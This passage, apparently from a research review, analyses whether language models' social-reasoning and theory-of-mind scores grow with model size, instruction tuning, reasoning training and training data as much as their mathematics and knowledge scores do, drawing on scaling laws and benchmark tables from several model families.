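| OLMo 2: 7B, 13B, 32B | 2.6, 13.8, 15.9 | −21.4, 9.6, 18.3 |

The researchers describe the overall trend as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in parameters adds about the same number of points. This pattern fits the instruct versions of Llama and Qwen reasonably well, but the base models level off much sooner. Qwen2.5's base score rises by 11.8 points from 0.5B to 3B, but by only 4.5 from 3B to 72B.

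The two columns aren't directly comparable because the researchers took the base models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters but asked the instruct models to write percentages. Small instruct models may have scored badly partly because they are poor at stating percentages. Llama's apparent decline from 8B to 70B may be an effect of compression. The researchers ran the 70B base model in a more compressed form, and in a separate check on an 8B Llama model, that kind of compression increased the error by the equivalent of about 3 points, as much as the decline.

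This skill seems less closely related to mathematics than to knowledge. Across eight models, the scores correlated at 0.48 with a competition mathematics test and at 0.94 with MMLU-Pro. But with so few models, the true correlation with mathematics could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9.

### Predicting a crowd and understanding one person

None of these tasks requires a model to work out what one person believes and why. Predicting how rural Bangladeshis answer a question about family requires information about what such people tend to say, whereas predicting where Maxi will look for his chocolate requires keeping track of what he saw. A model could learn a great deal about public opinion and still be wrong about where Maxi will look.

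A model can also do well on the other two tasks in the study by Ziems and colleagues without much insight into other minds. In the panel data, a respondent might report talking on the telephone with friends "once a day" in both 2001 and 2011, and a model that repeats the last answer will often be right. In many of the experiments, a model can do well by picking the option that has given the highest rewards so far, since most people do the same.

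Extra reasoning also affects the two kinds of task differently. DeepSeek's reasoning model did far better than its ordinary counterpart on nested beliefs, but in *SimBench*, extra reasoning lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score slightly, from 40.8 to 39.5. The results for surveys and experiments are therefore good evidence that scale improves a model's knowledge of how people typically behave. This should help with the parts of social reasoning that depend on such knowledge, including many Social IQa questions, but the results are little evidence of how scale affects performance on false-belief tests.

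### A scaling law for Social IQa

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) directly compare social reasoning with knowledge in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and used it to predict how OLMo 2 7B and 13B would score on eight tests, all in completion format. The ladder took about 1% of the compute that the two larger models needed.

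Their method also has two stages. The first predicts the loss on the correct answers from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The first two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. A, B, α, β and E are fitted to the ladder, and α and β don't mean the same thing here as in the earlier law. The second stage converts the loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve that starts near the guessing rate and climbs towards 100% as the loss falls.

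For the 7B and 13B models, the predictions were wrong by 1.2 and 1.7 points on Social IQa and by 0.6 and 0.3 on MMLU. Social IQa therefore improves with scale almost as predictably as a knowledge test. But the Social IQa predictions were accurate partly by luck, because for the 7B model the first stage overestimated the loss by 4.3% and the second overestimated the accuracy by 4.7%, and these errors partly cancelled out.

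The fitted formulas also show how much room each test has left. Putting the published values into them gives these accuracies:

| Test, in completion format | 7B, 4 trillion tokens | 13B, 5 trillion tokens | 32B, 6 trillion tokens | Unlimited size and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQa | 59% | 60% | 61% | 64% |
| MMLU | 52% | 54% | 58% | 77% |

Rounding in the published values could shift the MMLU figures by 2 or 3 points, but the contrast with Social IQa is much larger. At 7B, the predicted loss is about 0.05 above the floor for each benchmark on Social IQa and about 0.30 above it on MMLU. The law therefore predicts the flat Social IQa curve in the developers' tables.

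That limit probably reflects the completion format more than social understanding. Even a perfect judge of people couldn't predict the exact wording of one reasonable answer among many, and Llama 3 70B scored well above the limit when the prompt included the options. The fitted minimum loss of 0.95 may also be slightly too high, because the errors that Bhagia and colleagues report imply that OLMo 2 13B already had a loss of about 0.955.

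A law for the multiple-choice format would be more useful, but it can't be fitted to the ladder models, which are so small that they only guess when they have to answer with a letter. The 7B model's scores began to rise sharply after about 290 billion training tokens and the 13B model's after about 170 billion. Each model's scores rose at nearly the same point on every test, which suggests that the models were learning to use the letters rather than learning the subjects. Bhagia and colleagues could predict final multiple-choice scores only from the later part of this process, using results from the first quarter to half of the large models' own training, and they did this for MMLU but not for Social IQa.

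## What instruction tuning and reasoning training do to the comparison

Most tests of social reasoning use instruct or reasoning models, and developers don't always give every size the same further training. Models of different sizes therefore often differ in tuning too, as do Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, which Momentè and colleagues compared.

Even if every model were tuned the same way, tuning could still distort the comparison. If it adds 20 points to a small model's mathematics score and 5 to a large model's, the gain from size shrinks by 15 points. The same tuning may affect social reasoning scores quite differently.

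### Two sizes, before and after tuning

Separating size from tuning takes four scores: one for a small base model, one for a large base model, and one for the tuned version of each. The difference between the two base models shows the effect of size, and so does the difference between the two tuned ones. Comparing the small base model with the large tuned one adds two effects together:

large tuned − small base = (large base − small base) + (large tuned − large base)

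Complete sets of such scores on mathematics, knowledge and a social test are hard to find for a single family, so the table below combines three families. The social test is SimBench, where a score of zero means the model predicts a group's answers no better than an even split would. The GSM8K scores come from Google. The MMLU scores come from Meta for the base models and from Paech's list for the chat models, so the test conditions may differ slightly.

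| Test and models | Small base | Large base | Small tuned | Large tuned | Size gain, base | Size gain, tuned | Small base to large tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma 3 12B and 27B | 71.0 | 82.6 | 94.4 | 95.9 | 11.6 | 1.5 | 24.9 |
| SimBench, Gemma 3 12B and 27B | 7.7 | 5.5 | 18.6 | 18.3 | −2.2 | −0.3 | 10.6 |
| SimBench, OLMo 2 7B and 32B | 2.6 | 15.9 | −21.4 | 18.3 | 13.3 | 39.7 | 15.7 |
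| MMLU, Llama 2 7B and 70B | 45.3 | 68.9 | 45.8 | 63.0 | 23.6 | 17.2 | 17.7 |

Gemma 3 27B predicts people no better than Gemma 3 12B, whether we compare the base models or the tuned ones. The tuned 27B does score 10.6 points higher than the 12B base model, but all of that gain comes from tuning and from differences in how the researchers collected base and tuned models' predictions. Someone who compared only those two models could easily credit the gain to size.

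Even comparing only tuned models can mislead, because tuning changes the gain from size by the difference between its effects on the large and small models. On GSM8K, tuning adds 13.3 points to Gemma 3 27B and 23.4 to the 12B, so the gain from size falls by 10.1 points. The ceiling on scores explains only part of this drop, because the gain also halves in log-odds, from 0.66 to 0.33. Llama 2's gain in knowledge also falls, because chat training barely changed the 7B model's MMLU score and lowered the 70B's by about 6 points.

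On SimBench, by contrast, tuning triples OLMo 2's gain from size, mainly because the small tuned model does so badly. A researcher who tested only tuned models could therefore conclude that social prediction gains far more from size than mathematics does. False-belief tests of tuned models may instead understate the gain from size, because further training helped the smaller OLMo 2 models most on false-belief passages.

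### What tuning adds at each size

The cleanest and oldest evidence on knowledge comes from *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), in which researchers trained every size of the first LLaMA on the same mix of human-written and GPT-generated examples. All sizes improved on average, and the smallest improved most in relative terms. On MMLU and BBH, the 65B base model matched or beat its tuned version. The researchers inferred that tuning does little for abilities that are already strong in a model, and that careless tuning can make the model lose some of them.

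Mathematics follows a similar pattern. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports how often base and tuned models solved a problem in at least one of 20 attempts. On Math-500, tuning raised a 3B Llama 3 model from 29.0% to 67.2% and a 3B SmolLM from 72.0% to 86.2%. Among large models, the base version often matched or beat the tuned one. On GSM8K, an easier test, tuning helped small models only slightly and lowered Llama 3 70B's score from 95.4% to 91.5%.

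Twenty attempts show whether a model can reach the right answer at all. Tuned models may still be better at getting it on the first try, which is what users want and what most score tables measure. The GSM8K prompt also included eight worked solutions. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* explains that base models can't handle a question on its own and need examples of the pattern they should continue. With those examples in the prompt, base models have less to learn from tuning about the form of the task.

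Tuned small models may also be better at GSM8K than at mathematics in general. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) compared GSM8K with a version that chains two problems, so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. In small Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, tuning raised scores on the original test much more than on the chained one. The researchers also trained Gemma 2 27B on GSM8K solutions. After 100 steps, its score on the chained problems fell while its GSM8K score kept rising.

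Developers train models on problems like those in some tests more than others. If a small model's tuning includes thousands of problems like GSM8K's and few like Social IQa's, the gap between its mathematics score and the large model's will understate the gap in their ability. Mathematics will then appear to gain less from size than it does, and the gains in social reasoning will look larger by comparison.

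Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tried to remove such differences in task familiarity. They build on earlier work in which newer models beat older ones with the same training compute by an average of 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The gap closed once the researchers gave every model the same training for the test. By that measure, familiarity had inflated mathematics scores far more than knowledge scores.

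The paper's own method has two steps, both using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns from a reward. The first step trains the model on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the form of the task. In the second, the model answers each test question many times and is rewarded when an answer matches its most common one, so this step doesn't use the correct answers.

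Before this training, variants of Qwen2.5-Math 7B that other teams had tuned for reasoning outscored the base model by an average of 27 points. After the training, the gap almost vanished, and it was also small among 1.5B models. Only DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a stronger model's reasoning, kept an advantage.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the test. But they prepared the models with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, much like the training that produced several of the tuned models. The base model may have caught up by learning some of the same skills, in which case the original gap was partly real. Accuracy was nearly the same on the half of the test questions used for training and the held-out half, which rules out simple memorisation but not the possibility that the model learned those skills.

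Tuning raises social scores too. Sap and colleagues later tested newer OpenAI models on 400 Social IQa questions without worked examples. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 67.2%, compared with 55% for the largest GPT-3 with examples. Every model still did worse on questions about people other than the main character. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of its newer models, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from size and how much from tuning.

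### PaLM and Flan-PaLM

Comparing Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM isolates the effect of instruction tuning on performance in a social test. Both models have 540 billion parameters and the same pre-training, but only Flan-PaLM had instruction tuning. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) gave both models and three others a new test of nested beliefs.

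The test has seven stories of about 200 words, each involving three to five characters in situations such as an affair or a rivalry at work. Each story comes with 20 statements to judge true or false. Ten are about what characters think or feel, nested up to five levels deep, and ten are about facts, with matching complexity. The researchers asked about each statement in four ways, using two prompts and two orders of the words "true" and "false", and took whichever answer the model gave the higher probability.

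| Statements | PaLM | Flan-PaLM | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About mental states | 59.3 | 84.3 | 88.6 | 90.4 |
| About facts | 59.6 | 93.6 | 94.3 | 97.5 |

The human figures are higher than a typical person would score, because Street and colleagues took the majority answer to each statement from more than 29,000 people.

Instruction tuning alone raised accuracy on mental states by 25 points. Each score is based on 280 answers, but these come from only 70 statements. With a sample size of 70, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, still smaller than the gain. The improvement was clearest on the simplest beliefs, where accuracy rose from 64% to 100%. On the most deeply nested ones, it rose from 57% to 71%.

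Most of this gain probably had little to do with social reasoning, since the gain on factual statements was even larger, at 34 points. PaLM's answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. It answered "true" to 73% of statements when the question ended "true or false", but to only 47% when it ended "false or true". Flan-PaLM answered "true" about 58% of the time either way. When the order of two words changes a model's answers this much, the test can't measure what the model understands about facts or people. Tuning fixed this problem and revealed a gap between the two kinds of statement that PaLM's near-guessing had hidden.

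Street and colleagues write that PaLM did well on the factual statements and poorly on the others, but in their own figures the two scores are within half a point of each other. They also suggest that the potential for this kind of reasoning arises between 175 and 540 billion parameters, and that tuning then brings it out. The experiment can't establish such a threshold, because it has no small tuned PaLM to complete the two-by-two comparison of size and tuning, and because the 175-billion-parameter model is OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which differs from PaLM in much besides size.

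All five models were closed, and the researchers tested them between February 2023 and January 2024, so the scores are out of date. They still show how much tuning can improve performance when size stays the same. Few of the size comparisons on open-weight families show a gain as large as 25 points.

### When thinking at length helps and when it hurts

Reasoning training is another difference between models whose effect can be mistaken for that of size. Hou and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 did far better than the equally large DeepSeek-V3 on difficult questions about beliefs. The results of two later studies seem to conflict on whether such gains are typical.

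*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on three theory-of-mind tests: Hi-ToM, which tests nested beliefs; ToMATO, which asks about the thoughts and feelings of people in a conversation; and ToMBench, which covers a wide range of mental states. Two of the models, Qwen3 8B and 32B, let users turn written reasoning on or off, so their scores form a complete two-by-two comparison of model size and reasoning.

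| Test | 8B, thinking off | 8B, thinking on | 32B, thinking off | 32B, thinking on | Size gain, off | Size gain, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | 55.8 | 48.1 | 58.6 | 68.0 | 2.8 | 19.9 |
| ToMATO | 70.5 | 64.8 | 73.2 | 71.4 | 2.7 | 6.6 |
| ToMBench | 67.4 | 72.9 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 8.0 | 4.6 |

On Hi-ToM, increasing model size seems to improve scores much more when the models think first. The gain is 19.9 points with thinking and 2.8 points without it, which is within the margin of error of about 4 points. On ToMBench, thinking narrows the gap between sizes instead.

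Results for the other models were equally mixed. In every comparison within a model family, the reasoning model scored higher on ToMBench and lower on ToMATO, though the smallest gap on ToMATO was only half a point. On Hi-ToM, DeepSeek-R1 scored 54.9% and DeepSeek-V3 69.4%, the reverse of what Hou and colleagues found with questions from the same test.

Gong and colleagues blame two things, the first of which is reasoning for too long. R1's errors on Hi-ToM were concentrated in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, and the score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at its lowest reasoning setting to 69.3% at its highest. When they stopped Qwen3 8B after 1,500 tokens of reasoning and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%.

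A limit on output length could be a simpler explanation for much of this. The researchers capped every model's output at 2,048 tokens where they could, roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. Many of R1's long "errors" may be responses that were cut off before reaching an answer, and stopping a model early and making it answer would fix that problem. The cap would also explain why R1 got only 19.6% of the fourth-order questions right here, compared with 88% in the study by Hou and colleagues. Long deliberation may still do harm, but to show this the researchers would have to count unfinished responses separately from wrong ones.

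This also casts doubt on the 19.9-point gain from size. With its thinking cut off at 1,500 tokens, the 8B model scored slightly higher than the 32B model did without that limit. A detail of the test settings can therefore matter more than a fourfold difference in parameters. The 32B model might also improve with a well-chosen limit, so the two models aren't necessarily equal.

The second habit is working backwards from the answer options. Gong and colleagues saw reasoning models look for reasons to choose one of Hi-ToM's 15 containers instead of following the story. When the list of options was removed, R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%. Qwen3 8B rose from 48.1% to 62.9% with thinking but fell from 55.7% to 51.0% without it. Considering 15 options also makes responses longer, so the output cap may again have contributed to the reasoning models' lower scores with the list.

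Hiding the options until the model had finished thinking helped on Hi-ToM but not on the other two tests. Those tests ask more open questions, such as why one child smiles at another, and a model can reach a sensible answer that isn't among the options. Social IQa has the same problem in completion format.

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, by de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, reports a more favourable result. They gave short psychological tests to four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-5, and tested Anthropic's Claude with its thinking both on and off. The standard tests were too easy to show much. Claude answered the Sally-Anne stories perfectly either way and did about equally well in both modes on a set of stories about lies, jokes and sarcasm.

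Scores differed on 14 new questions that made small changes to familiar tests. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" himself and then reads the label. With thinking turned off, Claude first answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, and it earned half marks for correcting itself only when the researchers asked why. Overall, Claude scored 71% with thinking and 50% without, while R1 scored 64% and GPT-5 68%.

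De Haan and colleagues conclude that thinking helps models find the right answer more reliably when the wording changes, but does not give them a new kind of social understanding. This result rests on very few questions. The whole difference between Claude's two modes comes from six answers that got half marks instead of full marks.

Thinking also failed on four questions where a moved object was in plain sight or inside something transparent. No model got full marks on any of them. In one, a flower has been moved from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase, so Adu will see it as soon as he comes home. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. The researchers suggest that such questions require picturing the scene, but Claude's explanation suggests that it matched the question to the familiar story without checking for differences.

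### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies mostly measure different things. Gong and colleagues measured average accuracy on large tests, some with long stories and many options, under a tight length limit. De Haan and colleagues tested whether a model could handle a twist in a story of a few lines. A model can easily become more reliable on short altered stories while losing track of, or running out of space on, long ones. The studies disagree about what reasoning helps with, but neither tested the other's claim.

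De Haan and colleagues also reproduce another team's scores on a reworded version of ToMi, which complicate the idea of robustness. When OpenAI's o3-mini reasoned at its highest setting instead of its lowest, its accuracy rose from 62.5% to 99.5% on false-belief questions but fell from 65.5% to 28.5% on true-belief questions, so the average stayed at 64.0%. More reasoning made the model more likely to answer as if a character was mistaken, much as the word "thinks" does with OLMo 2.

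In the same results, R1 averaged 68.3% on the reworded ToMi, while Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 57.3% each. On a conversation test where a model must answer every question in a set correctly, R1 passed 37.9% of the sets and the other two passed none. R1 is a reasoning model and the others are not, but it is also many times larger, so we can't tell from these scores whether reasoning training or size made the difference.

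Neither study isolates the effect of reasoning training. Turning off thinking in Qwen3 or Claude doesn't change the trained parameters, so the comparison measures only the effect of writing out the reasoning. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge this and propose comparing reasoning models with their base models where developers have released both, as DeepSeek has.

### How to separate size from training

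A conclusive experiment would start with base models of at least three sizes from one family, trained on the same text. Every size would get the same instruction tuning, as in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, and then the same reasoning training. Researchers would test each model before tuning, after instruction tuning and after reasoning training. The tests would cover mathematics, knowledge and several kinds of social reasoning, with the same prompts, matched true-belief and false-belief questions, and an output limit high enough for every model to finish. Researchers could then calculate how much scores improve with size on each test at each stage. If social reasoning lagged behind mathematics only after tuning, the cause would be what developers chose to train the models on, not a limit on what scaling can achieve.

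The models could still differ in how much practice their original training text gave them for each test. To address this, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned every model on each test's own practice questions before giving it that test. They evaluated 61 models of up to 14B parameters, including base and instruct versions of several families, on 24 tests that included Social IQa and GSM8K.

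Equal preparation made the tests' rankings of the models much more similar. The average Kendall's τ between two tests rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and τ between the two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Social IQa's ranking also became more similar to those of other common-sense tests, with τ rising from 0.66 to 0.83 for WinoGrande and from 0.65 to 0.83 for PIQA. But its τ with GSM8K hardly changed, from 0.57 to 0.61, and its τ with MathQA fell from 0.74 to 0.67.

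Unequal practice therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason Social IQa and mathematics rank models differently. Some of the remaining disagreement may be noise, because the sample includes GPT-2 and Pythia models too small to solve many GSM8K problems. Rankings also can't show how fast each score rises with size. To measure that, researchers would need to calculate the gains within each model family from the prepared models' scores.

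Extending the method to all three kinds of test would take some care. Wang and Heckel point out that the practice questions supplied with MMLU are mostly about reading comprehension. They also found that one model's score on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on which reasoning examples they used to prepare it. Their alternative needs only one labelled question, but it rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. That answer is a reasonable guide in arithmetic, where correct solutions tend to converge, but on a question about how somebody feels, it may be a mistake the model makes repeatedly.

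## Whether training data explains the difference

Many developers now add large amounts of mathematics to their models' training data. Mathematics scores might therefore rise faster than social reasoning scores because of the added data rather than because size helps mathematics more.

In 2021, larger models seemed to gain rather little in mathematics. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) compared DeepMind's Gopher with its five smaller versions on 152 tasks. All six were trained on 300 billion tokens from the same collection, so the comparison isolates the effect of parameters and the compute that comes with them. Gopher beat the best smaller model by more than 25%, in relative terms, on 79 tasks and showed no gain on 16. The gains were largest in medicine, science, technology, social sciences and the humanities. The largest gain on a single task, from 16.8% to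 52.7%, was in detecting figures of speech. Size helped less with mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense, a group that includes Social IQa. On MMLU's high-school mathematics questions, Gopher did worse than a smaller model. Rae and colleagues thought scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning.

Mathematics and social reasoning were thus both among the areas that gained least from scale. Two years later, Llama 2 70B scored 42 points higher than Llama 2 7B in mathematics, but about 2 points higher on Social IQa. The training text was one difference between Gopher and Llama 2. Gopher's came from web pages, books, news, code and Wikipedia, with no separate source of mathematics.

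The tests had also changed. Rae and colleagues took whichever answer option Gopher gave the highest probability, so the model could not write out its working, whereas prompts for GSM8K usually include worked solutions for the model to imitate. The test format may therefore explain Gopher's small gains from size in mathematics as much as the training data does.

### Adding mathematics to OLMo 2

OLMo 2 allows a more direct check because its developers published scores from before and after they raised the share of mathematics in the training data. Mathematical web pages and code for proofs made up about 0.6% of the pre-training text. In mid-training, a short second stage, mathematics made up about a fifth of the 50-billion-token mix used for the 7B model. Most of this mathematics was synthetic, and some was made by changing the numbers in GSM8K's training questions.

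Walsh and colleagues report GSM8K scores at three points, shown in the table. The instruct versions had also undergone reinforcement learning on the training questions from GSM8K and MATH, a harder test.

| Stage | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B | Gain from 7B to 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pre-training | 3.3 | 24.1 | 37.3 | 56.2 | 32.1 |
| After mid-training | 43.8 | 67.5 | 75.1 | 78.8 | 11.3 |
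| Instruct version | 68.3 | 85.1 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 2.5 |

After mid-training, the 1B model outscored the 13B model from the earlier stage, and the 7B outscored the earlier 32B. Changing the training text raised these scores more than a fourfold increase in size did. But it helped the smaller models most, so the gain from size shrank. That gain also fell in log-odds, from 1.40 to 0.58 and then to 0.21, so the ceiling on scores isn't the main reason it shrank. The 13B and 32B models had longer mid-training runs than the other two, so the small models didn't improve more because they got more of the new text.

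The gap in mathematics between small and large models narrowed as developers trained more for mathematics, which is the opposite of what the training-data explanation predicts. If mathematics gained so much from size because developers train for it, more of that training should have widened the gap.

The 32B instruct model still does better than the 7B on harder problems, scoring 49.7% on MATH compared with 32.5%. Its advantage has almost disappeared only on GSM8K, which the synthetic training problems closely resemble.

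Mid-training also gradually lowers the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and this alone can improve a model. Walsh and colleagues therefore trained copies of the 7B model on different 50-billion-token mixes and tested each on 200 GSM8K questions. The model scored 28.5% at the start, 27.0% after more of the ordinary pre-training text, and 52.0% after a mix with added mathematics, so the lower learning rate alone didn't cause the improvement.

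A mix with instruction examples and question-and-answer pages, but no dedicated mathematics source, raised the GSM8K score to 46.0%. The margin of error is about 10 points, so the two results are hard to tell apart. Some of the improvement probably came from learning how to answer questions.

Training on just 576 million tokens, about a third of them mathematics, raised the score to 63.5%. The model had already been trained on roughly seven thousand times as much text. The form of the text also mattered. Training on a set of word problems with solutions in computer code left the score at 25.0%, but training on the same set after a language model had rewritten it in ordinary language raised the score to 65.5%.

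Kouwenhoven and colleagues report no meaningful change in false-belief scores from mid-training, though they give no figures. Over the same stage, the 7B model gained 43 points in mathematics and 20 points on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, so the benefits of mid-training extended beyond mathematics.

The researchers chose none of the new text to improve social reasoning, so this doesn't show that social reasoning is hard to improve through training. The false-belief test also didn't let the models write out their reasoning. When Hou and colleagues let their Logic-32B model reason at length, training on mathematics, code and guessing games raised its scores on questions about beliefs.

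### The gain from size in newer models

Developers have since made mid-training more ambitious. Ai2 mid-trained Olmo 3 on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and general-knowledge questions, along with instructions and examples of written reasoning. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using the same text to improve another open model's mathematics, coding, science and reasoning.

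Ai2 tested Olmo 3 and several other families of base models under the same conditions, and showed them the answer options for Social IQa. Each cell gives the scores of the smaller and larger model, then the total change in log-odds. The Social IQa figures are corrected for guessing, with an assumed ceiling of 100%.

| Family and sizes | GSM8K | MATH | Social IQa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 56.4, 81.2 (1.21) | 19.2, 40.2 (1.04) | 77.0, 83.5 (0.47) |
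| OLMo 2, 7B and 32B | 67.1, 77.6 (0.53) | 19.1, 31.0 (0.64) | 77.5, 82.3 (0.34) |
| Olmo 3, 7B and 32B | 75.5, 80.6 (0.30) | 40.0, 43.8 (0.16) | 80.3, 83.9 (0.28) |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 32B | 79.9, 81.1 (0.08) | 45.9, 56.7 (0.43) | 82.9, 86.6 (0.32) |

Mathematics gains more than twice as much as social reasoning in Llama 3.1. In Olmo 3, Social IQa gains about as much as GSM8K and more than MATH, but the differences are only 4 or 5 points, so the order isn't reliable.

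The change between the two Olmo generations is more informative. From OLMo 2 to Olmo 3, the MATH score rose by 20.9 points at 7B and 12.8 points at 32B, so the larger model's lead shrank from 11.9 points to 3.8. A ceiling effect can't explain this, because even the larger model solves fewer than half the problems.

Qwen2.5 is a partial exception. Its GSM8K score barely rises with size, but its MATH score still rises more than its Social IQa score. Alibaba hasn't published the training text, so we can't tell how much mathematics each model size was trained on.

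These results could be consistent with Gopher's if the benefit of scale depends on how much mathematics is in the training data. A larger model may gain little over a smaller one when there is very little mathematics and much more when there is a modest amount. When there is a great deal, the smaller model may partly catch up. This is speculative, because nobody has varied the amount of mathematics across several sizes of one model family, and Gopher's tests were different.

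### Which documents shape Olmo 3's answers

Training on more mathematics might not improve social reasoning much because the two depend on different kinds of text. Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty of Georgia Tech tested this in Olmo 3, whose training documents are public. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes their study.

The researchers used influence functions, which estimate how much a single training document affected a particular answer. The usual approach estimates, without retraining the model, how the document would change the model's parameters and whether that change would make the answer more or less probable.

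Olmo 3's training collection has about 1.26 billion documents, so the researchers sampled 5.68 million of them from 576 categories defined by topic and format. They combined the estimates into one score per category for each of four benchmarks: Social IQa, ARC-Challenge (school science), MMLU's social-science questions, and MMLU's science and mathematics questions.

Language models apparently learn social science and everyday social reasoning from different kinds of text. The documents that shaped answers about social science were much more like those behind the science and mathematics answers than those behind the Social IQa answers. Social IQa answers drew unusually heavily on literature, writing about social life, customer support and question-and-answer threads. The other three sets of answers drew more on explanatory text such as technical documentation.

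Matlin and Chakraborty then made Olmo 3 "unlearn" the most influential documents in the literature category. Its Social IQa score fell further than when they removed random documents from the same category. This supports their ranking of documents within literature but doesn't show that literature matters more than other categories. Ai2's account gives no effect sizes and doesn't report whether scores on the other benchmarks also fell. Influence estimates may also partly reflect similarity of style, since Social IQa questions are tiny stories.

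The finding could explain why OLMo 2's mid-training left false-belief scores unchanged. The mix favoured web pages that an automatic classifier had rated as academic and polished, and it added research papers, encyclopaedia articles and mathematics, but no separate source of fiction. Books alone may not be enough, however. They made up 27% of Gopher's training text, and its Social IQa scores still rose slowly with size, though the completion format probably hid part of the gain.

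### Reinforcement learning on belief stories

A stronger test is to train models for theory of mind as deliberately as developers train them for mathematics. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5 instruct models from 0.5B to 7B parameters in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*

They used 3,200 questions, most of them from a program that writes stories like those in Hi-ToM, the test of nested beliefs. The questions went up to the third order, and they kept fourth-order questions for testing. A model earned 2 points for a correct answer and lost 2 for a wrong one, and another point depended on whether it followed the required format. It wrote 16 responses to each question, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely.

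For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned the same models on the correct answers alone, with no reasoning to imitate.

| Test and training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM, before | 30.3 | 40.7 | 39.2 | 52.2 |
| Hi-ToM, after reinforcement learning | 70.8 | 79.2 | 81.2 | 83.3 |
| Hi-ToM, after fine-tuning on answers | 81.0 | 80.5 | 87.0 | 87.3 |
| Fourth-order questions, before | 23.8 | 25.2 | 27.5 | 28.8 |
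| Fourth-order questions, after reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 89.3 | 88.2 | 82.8 |
| Fourth-order questions, after fine-tuning on answers | 88.2 | 86.2 | 92.7 | 94.0 |

Targeted training raises social scores steeply and helps small models most, much as it does in mathematics. The difference between the 0.5B and 7B models' scores on Hi-ToM fell from about 22 points to 12.5 after reinforcement learning and to 6.3 after fine-tuning. A lack of such training could therefore explain why social scores have risen less than mathematics scores from one generation of models to the next.

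Some of the improvement may come from the prompts, which differed before and after training. Before training, the 0.5B model scored 29.4% on the two-choice ToMi test, where guessing should give 50%. It probably failed to answer in a usable form.

It is also unclear what the models learned. The 1.5B model's responses became 88% shorter while its Hi-ToM score nearly doubled. The two smallest models often just repeated the answer or copied the structure of the prompt. The 3B model's reasoning was shallow, though GPT-4.1 rated it 0.60 out of 1, up from 0.42 before training.

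A version of the 7B model built for long texts kept writing at length and tracked what each character had seen. When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini this model's reasoning with the conclusion removed, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 77.3%. The 3B model's reasoning raised that accuracy to 55.8%. The larger model therefore produced better reasoning, even where size hardly changed the models' own scores.

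Plain fine-tuning worked, which suggests that the stories contain patterns a model can use to answer without following anyone's beliefs. After reinforcement learning, the 0.5B model did better on fourth-order questions than on Hi-ToM as a whole, which includes much easier questions. The two sets of stories weren't identical, but a model that tracked beliefs step by step should do worst on the deepest questions.

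Scores on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K stayed about the same after reinforcement learning. They fell almost to zero after fine-tuning, perhaps because the models had learned to answer without writing out their working.

### Murder mysteries and mathematics

Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) report in *MARO* that social training can improve a model's mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on murder-mystery games, in which characters question one another and vote on who is guilty. The killer wins by escaping the vote, and the others by identifying the killer. They treated everything a winner said or did as a good example and everything a loser said or did as a bad one, with adjustments to balance the two sides.

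After the model was trained on the more complex of two scripts, its score rose from 55.4% to 59.4% on GSM8K and from 37.4% to 42.6% on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems. Cai and colleagues conclude that practice in social situations strengthens reasoning in general.

The low starting score casts doubt on this. Walsh and colleagues measured 83.8% on GSM8K for the same Qwen model, 28 points higher than the starting score here. The gap may mean that the scoring missed some of the original model's correct answers, and the training could have raised the score by making answers easier to extract. The model also became better at following instructions, which fits this explanation. On MATH-500, the 5.2-point gain is smaller than the margin of error of about 6 points.

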